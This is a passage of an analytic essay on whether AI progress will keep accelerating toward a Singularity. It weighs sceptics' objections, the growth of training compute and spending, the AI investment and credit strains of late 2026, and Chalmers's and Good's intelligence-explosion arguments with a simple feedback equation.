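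His example from computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves, divided by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so spending on equipment counts too. From 1971 to 2014, the density of transistors on a chip grew at a fairly constant rate while the number of researchers rose more than eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

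This is better evidence than Allen's examples or Chollet's simulation, because it measures both effort and result. But it supports both sides. Kurzweil can point out that the trend stayed smooth for more than four decades, through several recessions. The sceptics can answer that it stayed smooth only because the chip industry doubled its research effort about every ten years.

An eighteenfold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings of density means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. If the industry had stopped expanding its research, each doubling would have taken about 15 per cent longer than the last. By a rough calculation, ten doublings would then have taken about forty years instead of twenty.

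The finding also counts against Kurzweil's model, in which constant spending on computing is enough for exponential growth. By his own figures, the chip industry's revenue rose more than a thousandfold between 1958 and 2002, while the doubling time of price-performance fell only from two years to about one. If revenue is a fair guide to spending on computing, his model predicts a far greater acceleration than that.

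Falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion, however. A reader of *Summary* pointed out that progress can accelerate even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose AI systems do all the research on chips, and each doubling of chip density takes 15 per cent more effort than the last. If a doubling also doubles the systems' research output, the next one takes 58 per cent as long. If it raises their output by 10 per cent, the next one takes about 5 per cent longer and growth slows.

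Thorstad acknowledges that many supporters of the hypothesis build falling research productivity into their models. He replies that a small decline becomes a large one over many cycles of self-improvement, and that ideas run out whether humans or machines are looking for them. This is true, but it leaves out that gains in research output add up over many cycles too. The historical figures measure how quickly chip research got harder, but they can't be used to predict how much research AI systems will do, because people did nearly all of it until recently.

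### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If an algorithm spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on steps they can't, it will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this to AI development, where better hardware requires mines, factories, specialized machinery and power stations. Even a very capable AI couldn't make them all run thousands of times faster overnight.

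Thorstad is right that bottlenecks would slow an explosion, but he concludes that a single one would be enough to halt it. That doesn't follow, because research that speeds up tenfold and no more would still do a decade's work in a year. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to Bostrom's "fast" scenario, an explosion within minutes, hours or days. They are a weaker objection to one that takes several years, during which people or machines could build new factories. Much also depends on whether AI can keep improving through better algorithms on existing chips. Thorstad expects limits here too, because mathematicians and computer scientists have been refining search methods and neural networks for a long time, but he doesn't show how close those methods are to the best possible.

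His fourth reason is physical. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects make them hard to build and control. As engineers pack more of them into an area, the circuit needs more power and is more likely to overheat. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. In the discussion of *Summary*, a reader objected that energy would matter only if its cost had risen faster than computation, and said it had not. Thorstad referred to research on heat in chips and asked whether anyone doubted that superintelligence would need a lot of energy. Both could be right, because a chip can use more power each year while each calculation uses less.

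Physical limits will stop growth in hardware at some point, but not necessarily before machines reach human intelligence. Transistors on a flat chip are close to their limit, but Kurzweil's forecast already assumes that another kind of circuit will replace them.

### Capability that grows more slowly than hardware

Last, Thorstad argues that better hardware doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which Thorstad finds implausible. He says anyone who believes it has to explain what "intelligence" means here and why more of it should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI.

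Thorstad supports the point with a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power people used grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. He concludes that if intelligence grows less than proportionally to hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

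This conclusion doesn't follow. It would be correct if every tenfold increase in hardware added the same amount of intelligence. But if intelligence rises with the square root of hardware, which is also less than proportional, then hardware that doubles every two years gives intelligence that doubles every four. Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware in that case, but still exponentially.

The straight lines for chess and Go also depend on the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither ratings nor odds are the correct scale for intelligence, so the straight line is weak evidence that progress is slow.

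Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. A year later METR published its time horizons, which had doubled every seven months, or grown roughly a thousandfold in six years. Over about the same time, the training compute of the leading language models rose at least ten-thousandfold. The time horizon therefore grew more slowly than computation, as Thorstad would expect, but it still grew exponentially, which by his argument should require computing to grow faster than exponentially. Better algorithms account for part of the gain, so more computation alone would have achieved less.

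Thorstad could reply that the length of a task doesn't measure intelligence. The tasks that Anthropic's models can do became 180 times longer in two years, but that doesn't make the newer models 180 times more intelligent. This is a fair objection to using time horizons as proof of an intelligence explosion, but it matters less for forecasting when AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work.

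### The sceptics' claims after 2025 and 2026

AI is no longer the collection of narrow programs that Allen and Greaves described. One language model can now write software, play games and answer medical questions. Its developers trained a large network on large amounts of data, which is closer to building a mind from scratch, and they did so without the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need first. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, but AI has advanced even though neuroscientists haven't yet explained how the brain works. Whether this approach will lead to human-level ability in every field is still unknown, and the 2045 deadline is almost twenty years away.

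Chollet's claim that AI has made slow, linear progress since the 1950s is also out of date, at least for the software tasks that METR measures. His explanation has held up better, because he allowed that progress could be faster than linear if resources grew fast enough, and the computation used for leading models has grown far faster than the number of scientists ever did.

The results of 2025 and 2026 don't affect the arguments about factories, energy and the size of atoms, since higher test scores don't make power stations faster to build. They don't refute Bloom and his co-authors either, because capability can rise smoothly while the effort needed to raise it grows steeply. They also don't test Chollet's prediction that progress will slow when resources stop growing, because AI companies have kept spending more each year.

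## The case that growth depends on ever-rising spending

Kurzweil expects competition to keep computing growing through bad years. Sceptics such as Chollet expect research to slow down even when conditions are good. Other writers accept that AI has improved quickly since 2020, but point out that its developers achieved this by multiplying their spending year after year, which no company or economy can do for long. If they are right, the trend will slow once spending stops multiplying, even if spending never falls.

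### Money and better chips

Since training compute is spending multiplied by price-performance, their growth rates multiply too:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. It also estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5-fold.

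At this pace, a developer has ten times as much compute after 1.4 years and pays five to six times as much for it. If spending stays flat, compute grows only through better chips, and the same tenfold gain takes 5.8 years. The table shows how long that gain takes with other changes in spending, assuming in every case that price-performance grows at 49 per cent a year.

| Yearly change in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Time to ten times the compute |
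|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times as much | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| twice as much | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| up 50% | 2.2 times | 2.9 years |
| up 25% | 1.9 times | 3.7 years |
| flat | 1.5 times | 5.8 years |
| down 20% | 1.2 times | 13 years |
| down 33% | none | never |

If spending rises by 25 per cent a year, which would be fast growth in most industries, the wait becomes more than twice as long. Growth in compute therefore slows even while budgets are still rising.

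The flat-spending row assumes that chips will keep improving at their recent rate, which is uncertain. Epoch AI found that price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain nothing for a year or more and then a lot at once. If all of Nvidia's customers stopped increasing their spending, chip makers would also have less money for research, and Bloom and his co-authors found that chips have needed ever more research to keep improving. But weaker demand would also force chip makers to accept lower profits, so each dollar would buy more, a gain that could be large but would happen only once.

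Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers have made their runs 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A longer run costs more because it uses more computing time, but it doesn't need a bigger data centre. If compute grows fivefold a year, and longer runs supply a factor of 1.4 and better chips a factor of 1.49, spending on machines has to grow only about 2.4-fold. But runs can't keep getting longer, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way. Beyond about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI expects the leading runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers will have to increase their spending on machines faster or accept slower growth in compute, even if investors remain as generous as before.

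Better algorithms would partly offset flat spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year. Including this gain, effective compute would still grow about fivefold a year with flat spending, compared with more than seventeenfold on the present trend. A tenfold gain would then take 1.4 years instead of 0.8, a much milder slowdown than the table suggests. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute, so flat spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too, making the full 3.5-fold gain an optimistic assumption.

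### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov (2025) applied this reasoning in *Slowdown After 2028*, tracing three generations of the machines developers use to train their largest models.

| Year | Chips in the largest training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |

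Computing speed rose about 3.55-fold a year over this period, and the cost of a system rose about 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first sum was just about plausible, but that nobody would pay the second unless AI had by then become a commercial success large enough to transform the economy.

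Without such a success, spending levels off and compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that increase at the slower rate would take another 22 years, until about 2050. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024 under the slogan "this decade or bust". He argued that if AI doesn't reach human level while spending is growing rapidly, it may take much longer.

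Nesov also expected the second 2,000-fold increase to achieve less than the first, because developers are running out of text. He calculated that the largest model of 2028 would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed in 2025 held about 40 trillion. Developers can train on the same text several times, but each repetition helps less.

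Readers challenged Nesov's slow rate of growth. One noted that Nvidia's profits make up a large part of the cost of a training system, so prices could fall if demand weakened. Nesov answered that avoidable profits are at most 60 per cent of the total cost, and that removing all of them would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader, working from the supply side, guessed that chip factories would keep expanding by 30 per cent a year and chips would improve by 20 per cent, for combined growth of 56 per cent a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 49 per cent, it would take 19. These corrections change Nesov's date by a few years but not his conclusion, because growth of around 1.5 times a year is still far below 3.55 times.

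Nesov's assumption about spending matters more. So far developers have kept to his schedule or run slightly ahead of it. In November 2026 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, compared with 1.1 million for the 2026 system in Nesov's schedule. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it would reach about six million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion data centre, one of the largest under construction, should have the capacity of 3.7 million by then. This suggests that the largest sites may start to fall behind the trend before 2028, although developers can also spread one training run over several sites.

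Nesov's other worry, that reasoning training might not give models new abilities, now looks less serious. This training rewards a model for reaching answers that a computer can check, and in 2025 it was unclear whether it did more than bring out what models had already learned from text. Nesov cited a study in which models with this training did better than the original model when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had hundreds. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. These scores show that the method kept producing gains for two years, while compute was also growing quickly, though they don't show where the abilities come from.

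### What ten times the compute achieves

A slowdown in compute growth matters for the Singularity only if AI needs more compute to improve. In a series of essays on scaling, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most ways of using more compute are inefficient, because steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. If each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by one step, three steps require a thousand times as much compute. A step takes 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, but 5.8 years if spending stays flat and algorithms don't improve.

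Epoch AI's capabilities index rises in a straight line while training compute grows exponentially, as Ord describes. The index gains 14 points a year, or about 20 for every tenfold increase in compute. Better algorithms produced some of those points, so compute alone adds fewer than 20. But as with the chess ratings Thorstad used, the straight line depends on how the scale was built, and METR's time horizon has grown exponentially over the same years.

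Ord thinks developers have already used some of the cheap options. Reasoning training used little compute at first, so they could increase it many times over without making the whole training run much more expensive. In early 2026, he estimated that they could increase it about tenfold once more before it cost as much as training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Developers can also let a finished model think longer about each question, but they then pay for the extra thinking every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore expected little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

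He also warned that test scores could hide the change. METR's time horizon measures whether a model can complete a task and takes little account of the cost, so it can keep rising while each success becomes more expensive. Reasoning training also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which are the fields that most tests cover. Scores from 2026 can't disprove a prediction about 2027, but growth on Epoch AI's index would have to fall well below 14 points a year before anyone could say the prediction had come true.

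### Investors who wait for results

In Nesov's account, growth slows when the money runs out. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho (2025), in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that it slows earlier, because investors want to see what the last expansion earned before they pay for the next. The hardware for one large data centre already cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost about $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to expand about tenfold at a time.

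The length of each step depends on the lead time, which is the time between planning a new model and releasing it. Larger projects have longer lead times.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
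| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time. A company that waits for results before every tenfold expansion can grow at most 3.2-fold a year if the lead time is two years, and 1.8-fold if it is four. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. After adjusting for lead times, Edelman and Ho put that date at about 2035.

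Edelman and Ho list several ways they could be wrong. xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two is normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for everything in advance. Investors might also learn to judge a model's commercial value from tests instead of waiting for sales. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, though possibly a smaller one.

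Events since then support their estimate of building times better than their view of investors. Epoch AI now estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build. But the largest technology companies raised their spending to more than $800 billion in 2026 while it was still unclear how AI would earn the money back, and investors mostly accepted this until October.

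### Whether revenue can keep up

Developers won't need patient investors if AI earns enough. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that revenue could sustain the trend to the end of the decade. The largest models of 2030 would then require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which could be worthwhile if AI automates a significant share of work in the economy. AI developers' revenue was roughly tripling each year when Epoch AI made the estimate, and at that pace it would pass several hundred billion dollars before 2030. OpenAI describes a cycle in which more compute leads to better models, which bring in more revenue to pay for more compute.

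The cycle sustains the growth of compute only if revenue grows fast enough. If a developer always spends the same share of its revenue on compute, and that revenue triples every year, its compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as the present trend. Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, grew more slowly. Its revenue rose by 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 to $46 billion, its fastest growth in almost five years, according to the German stock-market report *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* (2026). If spending rose at that rate, compute would still roughly double each year and grow tenfold in a little over three years. That is less than half the speed that forecasters have been extrapolating.

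Server makers' forecasts suggest that demand is still strong. In November Dell, which makes servers for AI data centres, raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in 2026, and its rival HPE also raised its revenue forecast. AI developers' sales are less reassuring. Mint's *AI spending vs returns* relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below what the company had signalled, and adds that growth in Anthropic's quarterly sales had slowed. The consultancy Gartner calculated that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but it expects AI services to bring them no more than $3.6 trillion.

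Gartner's figure is a forecast about products that change every few months, so the gap may turn out smaller. But a shortfall of that size could affect compute before 2030, because lenders and shareholders act on what they expect. They could cut funding even if they think AI is useful, if they expect competition to push prices down and pass most of the benefit to customers.

### The money in late 2026

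The five largest spenders planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Analysts expect the total to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

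That would be an increase of about a fifth to a quarter. If the companies spend the same share on chips as before, and chips keep improving at 49 per cent a year, they would add about 1.8 times as much capacity as the year before. Epoch AI has measured growth of 2.5-fold a year in newly sold capacity since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. So even if every company carries out its plans for 2027, the expansion will probably slow. The leading developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. This can continue for some years, but not indefinitely, because a developer's share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

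In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure was larger than the cash their businesses brought in. Only Microsoft still had cash left over. For two decades, big technology companies could pay for almost anything out of their own profits. Now most of them need lenders and shareholders to fund part of the expansion, which makes the trend in compute more dependent on financial markets.

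When markets became nervous in October, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing from 51 data centres and has $72 billion in liabilities, was hit first. Its bonds fell so far that investors saw a more than 60 per cent chance of default, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Analysts disagreed about the cause. In Reuters' *Analysts react to Coreweave debt woes, AI selloff*, the head of one research firm blamed rising interest rates and saw no sign that demand for AI was weakening. A fund manager in Singapore thought investors had begun to doubt the demand for computing, partly because heads of AI companies were calling for slower development.

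Share prices fell at the end of October, after the big companies reported their results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent in their worst day ever. On 30 October the companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) reported that by 2 November the index was more than 10 per cent below its 6 October peak. This was its third fall of that size in 2026, but it was still 11 per cent higher than at the start of the year.

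Lenders then became more cautious. On 9 November Reuters reported that some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to finance more, even when a company such as Google or Anthropic guaranteed the payments. Many investors already held as much AI debt as they wanted. But Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. OpenAI also had trouble raising money from shareholders. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that it lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed only about $11 billion.

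The largest companies could still raise money. In the same weeks, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion and Microsoft $25 billion, and Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion by selling shares, explaining that it wanted to do so before other companies used up the available money. Investors charged the largest companies only slightly more interest than before, but CoreWeave had to pay much more. By 25 November its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A credit squeeze is therefore most likely to hurt firms like CoreWeave, which matter to the trend because Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI rent computing from them. If such a firm goes bankrupt, however, a new owner can still run its chips.

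Some of the stock market's losses were reversing by December. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had risen for three days in a row up to 1 December, although Nvidia was still about 34 per cent below its October peak. Three days later Nvidia fell another 7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

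### Share prices and construction

These falls in share prices don't reduce the computing capacity already in data centres. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, and it may make managers more careful, but growth in compute slows only when companies order fewer chips or build less. The big companies hadn't announced any such cuts by early November. When they reported their results, they still planned to spend more in 2027, which was one reason their shares fell.

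A cut in spending would also take time to affect computing capacity. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so the companies had already started most of the sites due to open in 2027. A loan refusal in November 2026 mainly affects capacity that would have opened in late 2028 or afterwards. Cancelled chip orders could have an effect sooner. Early 2027 will be too soon to judge from compute figures whether the autumn's sell-off mattered.

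Many projects did run late in 2026, but mostly for other reasons. Residents object to data centres' use of electricity and water and fear higher electricity bills. *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports counts from other newspapers that at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion met local opposition in the first quarter of the year, and that opponents blocked or delayed another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second. Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to need 66 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, but it expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about half of that planned for 2028.

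More money can't remove these limits quickly. A developer can pay extra for gas turbines or fuel cells, as SpaceX reportedly plans to do for a data centre in Texas, but a large power plant takes two to three years to build and an advanced chip factory four to five. While power and chips are scarce, extra spending partly raises prices and adds little compute. Similarly, a moderate cut in spending shortens the queue for chips and power before it reduces how much compute companies install. The simple split into spending and price-performance therefore exaggerates the effect of such a cut, but it becomes accurate once a cut is large enough to leave factories and power lines idle.

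Local opposition and lenders' caution also reinforce each other. US banks now check whether a project has permits and local support before they lend, because a delayed data centre earns nothing while its loans accrue interest. Loans of about $18 billion for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico ran into trouble after delays with power permits. The Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections made investors expect stricter rules for data centres, which added to the pressure on AI companies' shares and bonds.

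### Recession as cause and as effect

A recession could hit AI as an outside shock, which is how critics of the extrapolation usually treat it. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which companies cut early in a downturn. Businesses trying to save money may also cancel AI services they don't yet depend on. Banks would lend less too, and in November 2026 lenders were already testing whether AI projects could repay their debts in a recession. Most of the large companies have negative free cash flow, so a fall in revenue would force them to build less or to borrow more when loans were hard to get.

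AI spending is now so large that cutting it could itself cause a recession. Chip makers, builders and power companies would lose orders. Insurers, mutual funds and private investors would lose money on the AI debt they hold, and households with shares in technology companies would feel poorer and spend less. The economist Paul Krugman, writing after the shares of the largest cloud companies had fallen 27 per cent from their peak, judged that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession. He expects it would be deeper than the slump after the 1990s technology boom, though he calls the depth highly uncertain. He also thinks unemployment would stay high for several years.

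Krugman's prediction is conditional, since he doesn't claim to know whether AI is a bubble or whether the fall in share prices marks its end. He bases it on what happened after earlier bubbles, which is reasonable evidence about the economy but weak evidence about AI research. If he is right, cuts in AI spending and a weaker economy would reinforce each other. For example, if every $100 billion cut from AI spending weakened the economy enough to cause another $30 billion of cuts, an initial cut of $100 billion would lead to a total of about $143 billion. The cuts would also come all at once, because the few companies involved share lenders and suppliers.

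The US economy showed no sign of recession by the beginning of December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024, and that manufacturing grew in November for the eleventh month in a row. These figures are too early to show the effects of the autumn's sell-off. AI could also lose funding without a recession. With growth strong and inflation higher than expected, traders saw a nearly 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December. Higher rates raise the cost of every data centre that relies on borrowed money, which can slow the growth of compute even when the economy is healthy.

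## The case that an intelligence explosion needs no smooth trend

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs one machine that is good enough at designing machines, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2128. It doesn't need a curve to reach some level by some year, which is what Kurzweil, his critics and the writers who worry about spending all argue over. A recession could postpone the machine, but once it exists, progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and past growth rates are a poor guide to that.

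In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought there was a good initial case that whenever human-level AI arrived, an intelligence explosion would follow.

### From one machine to the next

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, which would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers replaced this certainty with his three-step argument, so critics can dispute each step separately: AI reaches human level, then surpasses every human, then far surpasses every human.

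Chalmers bases his case for human-level AI mainly on the brain. He argues that it is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human designers should be able to do it faster. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument less weight because intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Only beings that evolved intelligence can ask how likely that was, so they can infer little about the odds from their own existence.

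Going beyond the human level requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is brain simulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, which supports Chalmers's argument. But developers have extended the method largely by multiplying compute, so going beyond the human level could still be expensive.

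The last step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown a hundredfold. That takes 49 years if a generation lasts a year, and about four years if it lasts a month. The generations don't have to come at regular intervals, and a five-year halt would delay the hundredfold gain by five years but not prevent it.

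### What could stop the sequence

Critics attack the proportionality thesis more often than any other premise. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement is only about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical point but leaves open whether real machines would keep improving that much. Chalmers also offers an example in support of the thesis, though one case is weak evidence for a rule about every generation of machines. He suggests that a modest difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

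The loop could also run without improving much that people care about. Chalmers notes that the argument doesn't require a general measure of intelligence. It works for any ability, such as his example of programming, that lets a system build another system with more of the same ability. But a machine that keeps getting better at programming might not get better at ending wars or solving scientific problems. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are linked for an explosion to matter, though he says it is an open question how strongly they are linked.

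Even a machine that could build a better successor might never do so. Chalmers divides the "defeaters" that would prevent this into unfavourable situations and missing or contrary motives. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of some resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines and thinks much the same is true of money. He was writing in 2010, when nobody was paying tens of billions of dollars for a single training system, and he gave no costs. His confidence about money is reasonable if each generation can run on the machines of the last, but doubtful if each needs a new data centre.

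Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will choose not to pursue it. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, governments might forbid them, and the machines might see no advantage in creating their own replacements. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would build the machines first. A recession is a different kind of obstacle because it would temporarily take away the means to build the machines without changing people's desire to build them.

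### The feedback equation

*New report*, a post announcing the 40,000-word study *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the central issue as whether a mind can reinvest its gains in making itself smarter, and whether this process dies out or blows up. Economists and AI forecasters often write the process as

dA/dt = k × Aᵖ.

Here A is the AI's capability and dA/dt is how fast it improves. The exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into research, and k covers everything else that affects the pace, such as the number of chips. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

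| Doubling | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| 5th | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| First ten together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

With p = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the doubling times (12 + 8.5 + 6 + …) add up to about 41 months, at which point A becomes infinite in the formula. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but A never stops growing.

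Smooth exponential growth needs p to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. If AI takes over AI research, there is therefore little reason to expect the old exponential to continue, because the feedback would probably make growth either speed up or slow down. We can't tell which from the past trend, because people did most of the work behind it.

The equation also shows how an interruption would affect growth. Suppose p = 1.5 and a crisis permanently halves k at the start. Every doubling then takes twice as long, and the formula reaches infinity after 82 months instead of 41. If k halves for one year and then recovers, the delay is six months. A complete one-year standstill delays growth by a year. These interruptions don't change p, so they don't turn an explosion into a slowdown.

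A loss of chips may also reduce k by less than it seems. In models that measure AI labour by the compute available to run it, doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a company that loses half its chips loses about 29 per cent of its research output.

### Chess as a warning

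The computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that the feedback would be strong enough. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in a Princeton CITP series, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent. He agreed that growth rates can't rise indefinitely, but wrote that the important question is whether the world still has room to grow by 10 or 100 per cent a year, which he said most people would call a singularity.

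In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten based a more specific argument on chess programs. Their Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow with time T roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether the comparison holds, but he found it very plausible and concluded that the burden of proof is on those who believe in an explosion.

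The straight line comes from the logarithmic Elo scale, as in Thorstad's chess example. Toby Ord makes this point in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and adds that the choice between a scale and its logarithm doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity. If a number passes every limit by some date, its logarithm does too. An explosion depends on how much a better machine speeds up the design of the next one, and the chess record doesn't measure that, because strong chess programs don't write stronger ones. Felten's argument is enough to reject Good's "unquestionably", but it doesn't show that self-improvement would be slow.

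### Measuring the returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to use data to estimate how strong the feedback is. They imagine AI systems that do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. In their simplest example, one system writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems.

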